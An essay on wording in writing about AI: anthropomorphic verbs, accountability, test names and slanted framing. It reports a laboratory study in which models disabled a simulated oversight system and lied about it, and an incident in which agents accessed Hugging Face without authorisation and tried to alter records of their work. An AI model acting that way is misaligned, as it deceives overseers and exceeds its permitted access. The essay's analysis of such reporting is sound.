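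Bengio and colleagues are more precise when they quote forecasts. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 percent for specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent for superforecasters. Readers can see who made each estimate and what it was about. In the next sentence, though, Bengio and colleagues write that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, and readers have to work out which forecasters they mean. It was presumably the superforecasters, since the specialists were already at 20 percent.

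Reassuring claims need numbers too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines the claim that releasing an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It depends on two smaller claims, that the system wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a company is 90 percent sure of each and that the two are independent. The chance that both are true is

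0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

"The system is safe" conceals a 19 percent chance that at least one of the claims is false.

### "Wants", "decides" and who is responsible

Much of the advice about AI language is to avoid verbs normally used for people. The best reason to avoid them is accountability. Brookings argues that "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between a program that produces a score and an institution that chooses to act on it. People pick the data, the objective and the threshold, so Brookings wants laws to reserve "decide" for people and institutions. It would replace "AI verifies identity" with a sentence that names the contractor who runs the face-matching program, the developer who trained it and the thresholds it uses. Precise wording also helps buyers. They can't check whether a system works if the contract only requires it to "see an apple", but they can if the contract specifies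 the lighting conditions and the acceptable error rate.

According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender sort human-like descriptions of AI into eight categories and suggest replacements. For example, "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT", and "artificial intelligence" becomes "probabilistic automation". They fear that human-like language leads people to trust AI too much, to assume that a program that writes well can also give medical advice, and to overlook who is responsible. They also think some groups, such as elderly people, may suffer more than others.

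Experiments give little support to the fears about trust and responsibility. Hou and colleagues ran one, and Inie, Druga, Zukerman and Bender reported another in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). The argument from accountability is therefore most convincing for laws and contracts, where a court may have to decide what a verb means. Brookings itself accepts that human-like language may be harmless in everyday conversation.

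An older objection is that researchers can fool themselves with the names they choose. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who named a part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then took for granted that it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" and trying to convince people that G0034 implements some part of understanding. In an extract quoted in TurnTrout's *Danger of suggestive terminology*, McDermott says that in ordinary programming it is "liberating and enlightening" to name things by their purpose. An ordinary programmer usually knows that the part does what its name suggests, but in AI that is often what researchers are trying to find out.

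The names of tests can mislead in the same way. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) traces headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading" to tests that researchers had named after broad human skills. In that case, a program had beaten people on one set of questions. AI has improved enormously since then, but journalists should still report what a test measured as well as its name.

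#### When a human verb earns its place

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended applying verbs normally used for people to machines, because doing so helps us predict what they will do. Someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing its code. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Programmers do something similar when they say that a program "got confused". Wheeler (2013), a software developer, quotes the suggestion that programmers who talk this way are showing humility, because they acknowledge that simple rules can produce behaviour that nobody fully understands.

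If "wants" is a prediction, it can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. An observer would naturally have said that the agent wanted the coin, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. "It goes to where the coin used to be" would have predicted this correctly. A writer who says that a system wants something should therefore be able to say what the system will do when circumstances change, and ideally point to a test.

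Bengio and colleagues use a similar method for "deception", which they define as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. They add that they assume nothing about whether the system is conscious. Their definition lets writers use a helpful word without the implication that most often causes arguments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns against inferring any kind of mind, human-like or alien, from performance alone. A writer who defines deception by behaviour doesn't need to make that inference.

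Writers need to define technical terms in the text, because many readers will otherwise assume the everyday meaning. The philosopher Travis LaCroix and two colleagues, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *“Basically pleasant bureaucrat” vs. “Sexy murder poet”* (2026), argue that words such as "agent", "alignment" and "hallucination" carry both a narrow technical meaning and a broad human one. A company can then advertise with the broad meaning and retreat to the narrow one when someone objects.

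Some of the proposed replacements lose information that matters for safety. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Inie recommend writing about what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", because "good at" suggests that it has skills. This works well for a product review, but a model that is good at finding security flaws has that ability even if its maker intends it for writing emails. Describing only a system's intended uses leaves out what it might do that nobody intended, which is what worries people who fear losing control of AI.

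Writers can say that AI agents "attacked" a target and still hold people responsible by naming them in the same sentence. "OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, and four days later its agents attacked Hugging Face" describes what both the company and the agents did. "The agents attacked Hugging Face" leaves out the company, and "OpenAI's tests resulted in unauthorised access" leaves out what the agents did.

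### One incident in two sentences

Bengio and colleagues report a laboratory study in which researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system, and when the researchers confronted them, they made false statements about what they had done. The two careless sentences in the table are invented, but both resemble common reactions to studies like this one.

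| | Careless version | Careful version |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | AI has turned on its makers: it switched off its safety controls and lied to cover its tracks. | In a laboratory test, AI models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and made false statements about it. Nobody has shown how to rule out similar behaviour with real oversight systems. |
| Dismissive | Researchers ordered a chatbot to misbehave in a make-believe test, and it obeyed. | In a laboratory test, AI models disabled a simulated oversight system and made false statements about it. The researchers had told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", so the test doesn't reveal how often models would do this under normal instructions. |

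The alarming sentence leaves out the instruction and the fact that the oversight system was simulated. "Turned on its makers" also implies a rebellion, but the models were pursuing a goal the researchers had given them. "Lied" is the most defensible word in the sentence, if the writer defines it by behaviour, as Bengio and colleagues do with "deception".

The dismissive sentence misstates the researchers' instructions. The researchers told the models to achieve a goal, not to disable the oversight system or make false statements about it. The system the models disabled was "make-believe", but the word also suggests that we can't learn anything about real systems from the result, which the writer hasn't argued for.

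The careful versions still lead readers toward different conclusions, as they should, because their writers point out different gaps in the evidence. But each writer could accept every statement in the other's version. They could then argue about how models behave under normal instructions, which is a question that evidence can answer. The Hugging Face breach is relevant because OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their work, although their instructions allowed only one way to reach the answer.

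### Grave risks and slanted words

People who think AI may end humanity can use plain words without understating the danger. "Everyone could die" is plain and alarming, while "security incident", OpenAI's phrase for the breach, is mild and not very informative. Arithmetic can be alarming too. A 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War.

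The objection has more force if readers tend to underrate dangers they have never experienced. A frightening metaphor might then bring their beliefs closer to the truth. But the writer would have to know that readers err in that direction, and by how much. Someone who believes the public exaggerates the danger could defend soothing metaphors with the same argument. A writer who wants to inform readers can instead say that people underrate unfamiliar risks and give the evidence, so that readers can judge whether they have made that mistake.

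Plain writing may attract fewer readers. Vivid facts can partly make up for this, as long as the writer says how typical those facts are.

Another objection is that no wording is neutral, so advice to write neutrally only asks writers to hide their slant. *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI*, for example, replaces the claim that AI "recognizes" a face with an account of a program that compares pixels to a reference set and returns the most probable match. It then calls this "crunching numbers" and notes that the phrase is another metaphor. The mechanical description is also slanted, because it makes AI sound like a calculator, and therefore harmless. Even the technical term "bias" implies that an unbiased model is possible, as designers cited by Making Science Public point out.

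The objection is right that no wording is neutral, but some wordings are still better than others. A writer can show a sentence to a few people who don't know the story and ask them what happened. If they think that the models in the laboratory study disabled a real safety system, or that the researchers told the models to do so, the sentence has misled them, and the writer can fix it without finding a neutral vocabulary. Opponents are useful test readers because they notice slants that the writer's friends share. The two sides behind the joint text on AI 2027 and "normal technology" agreed on whole paragraphs while disagreeing about the future.
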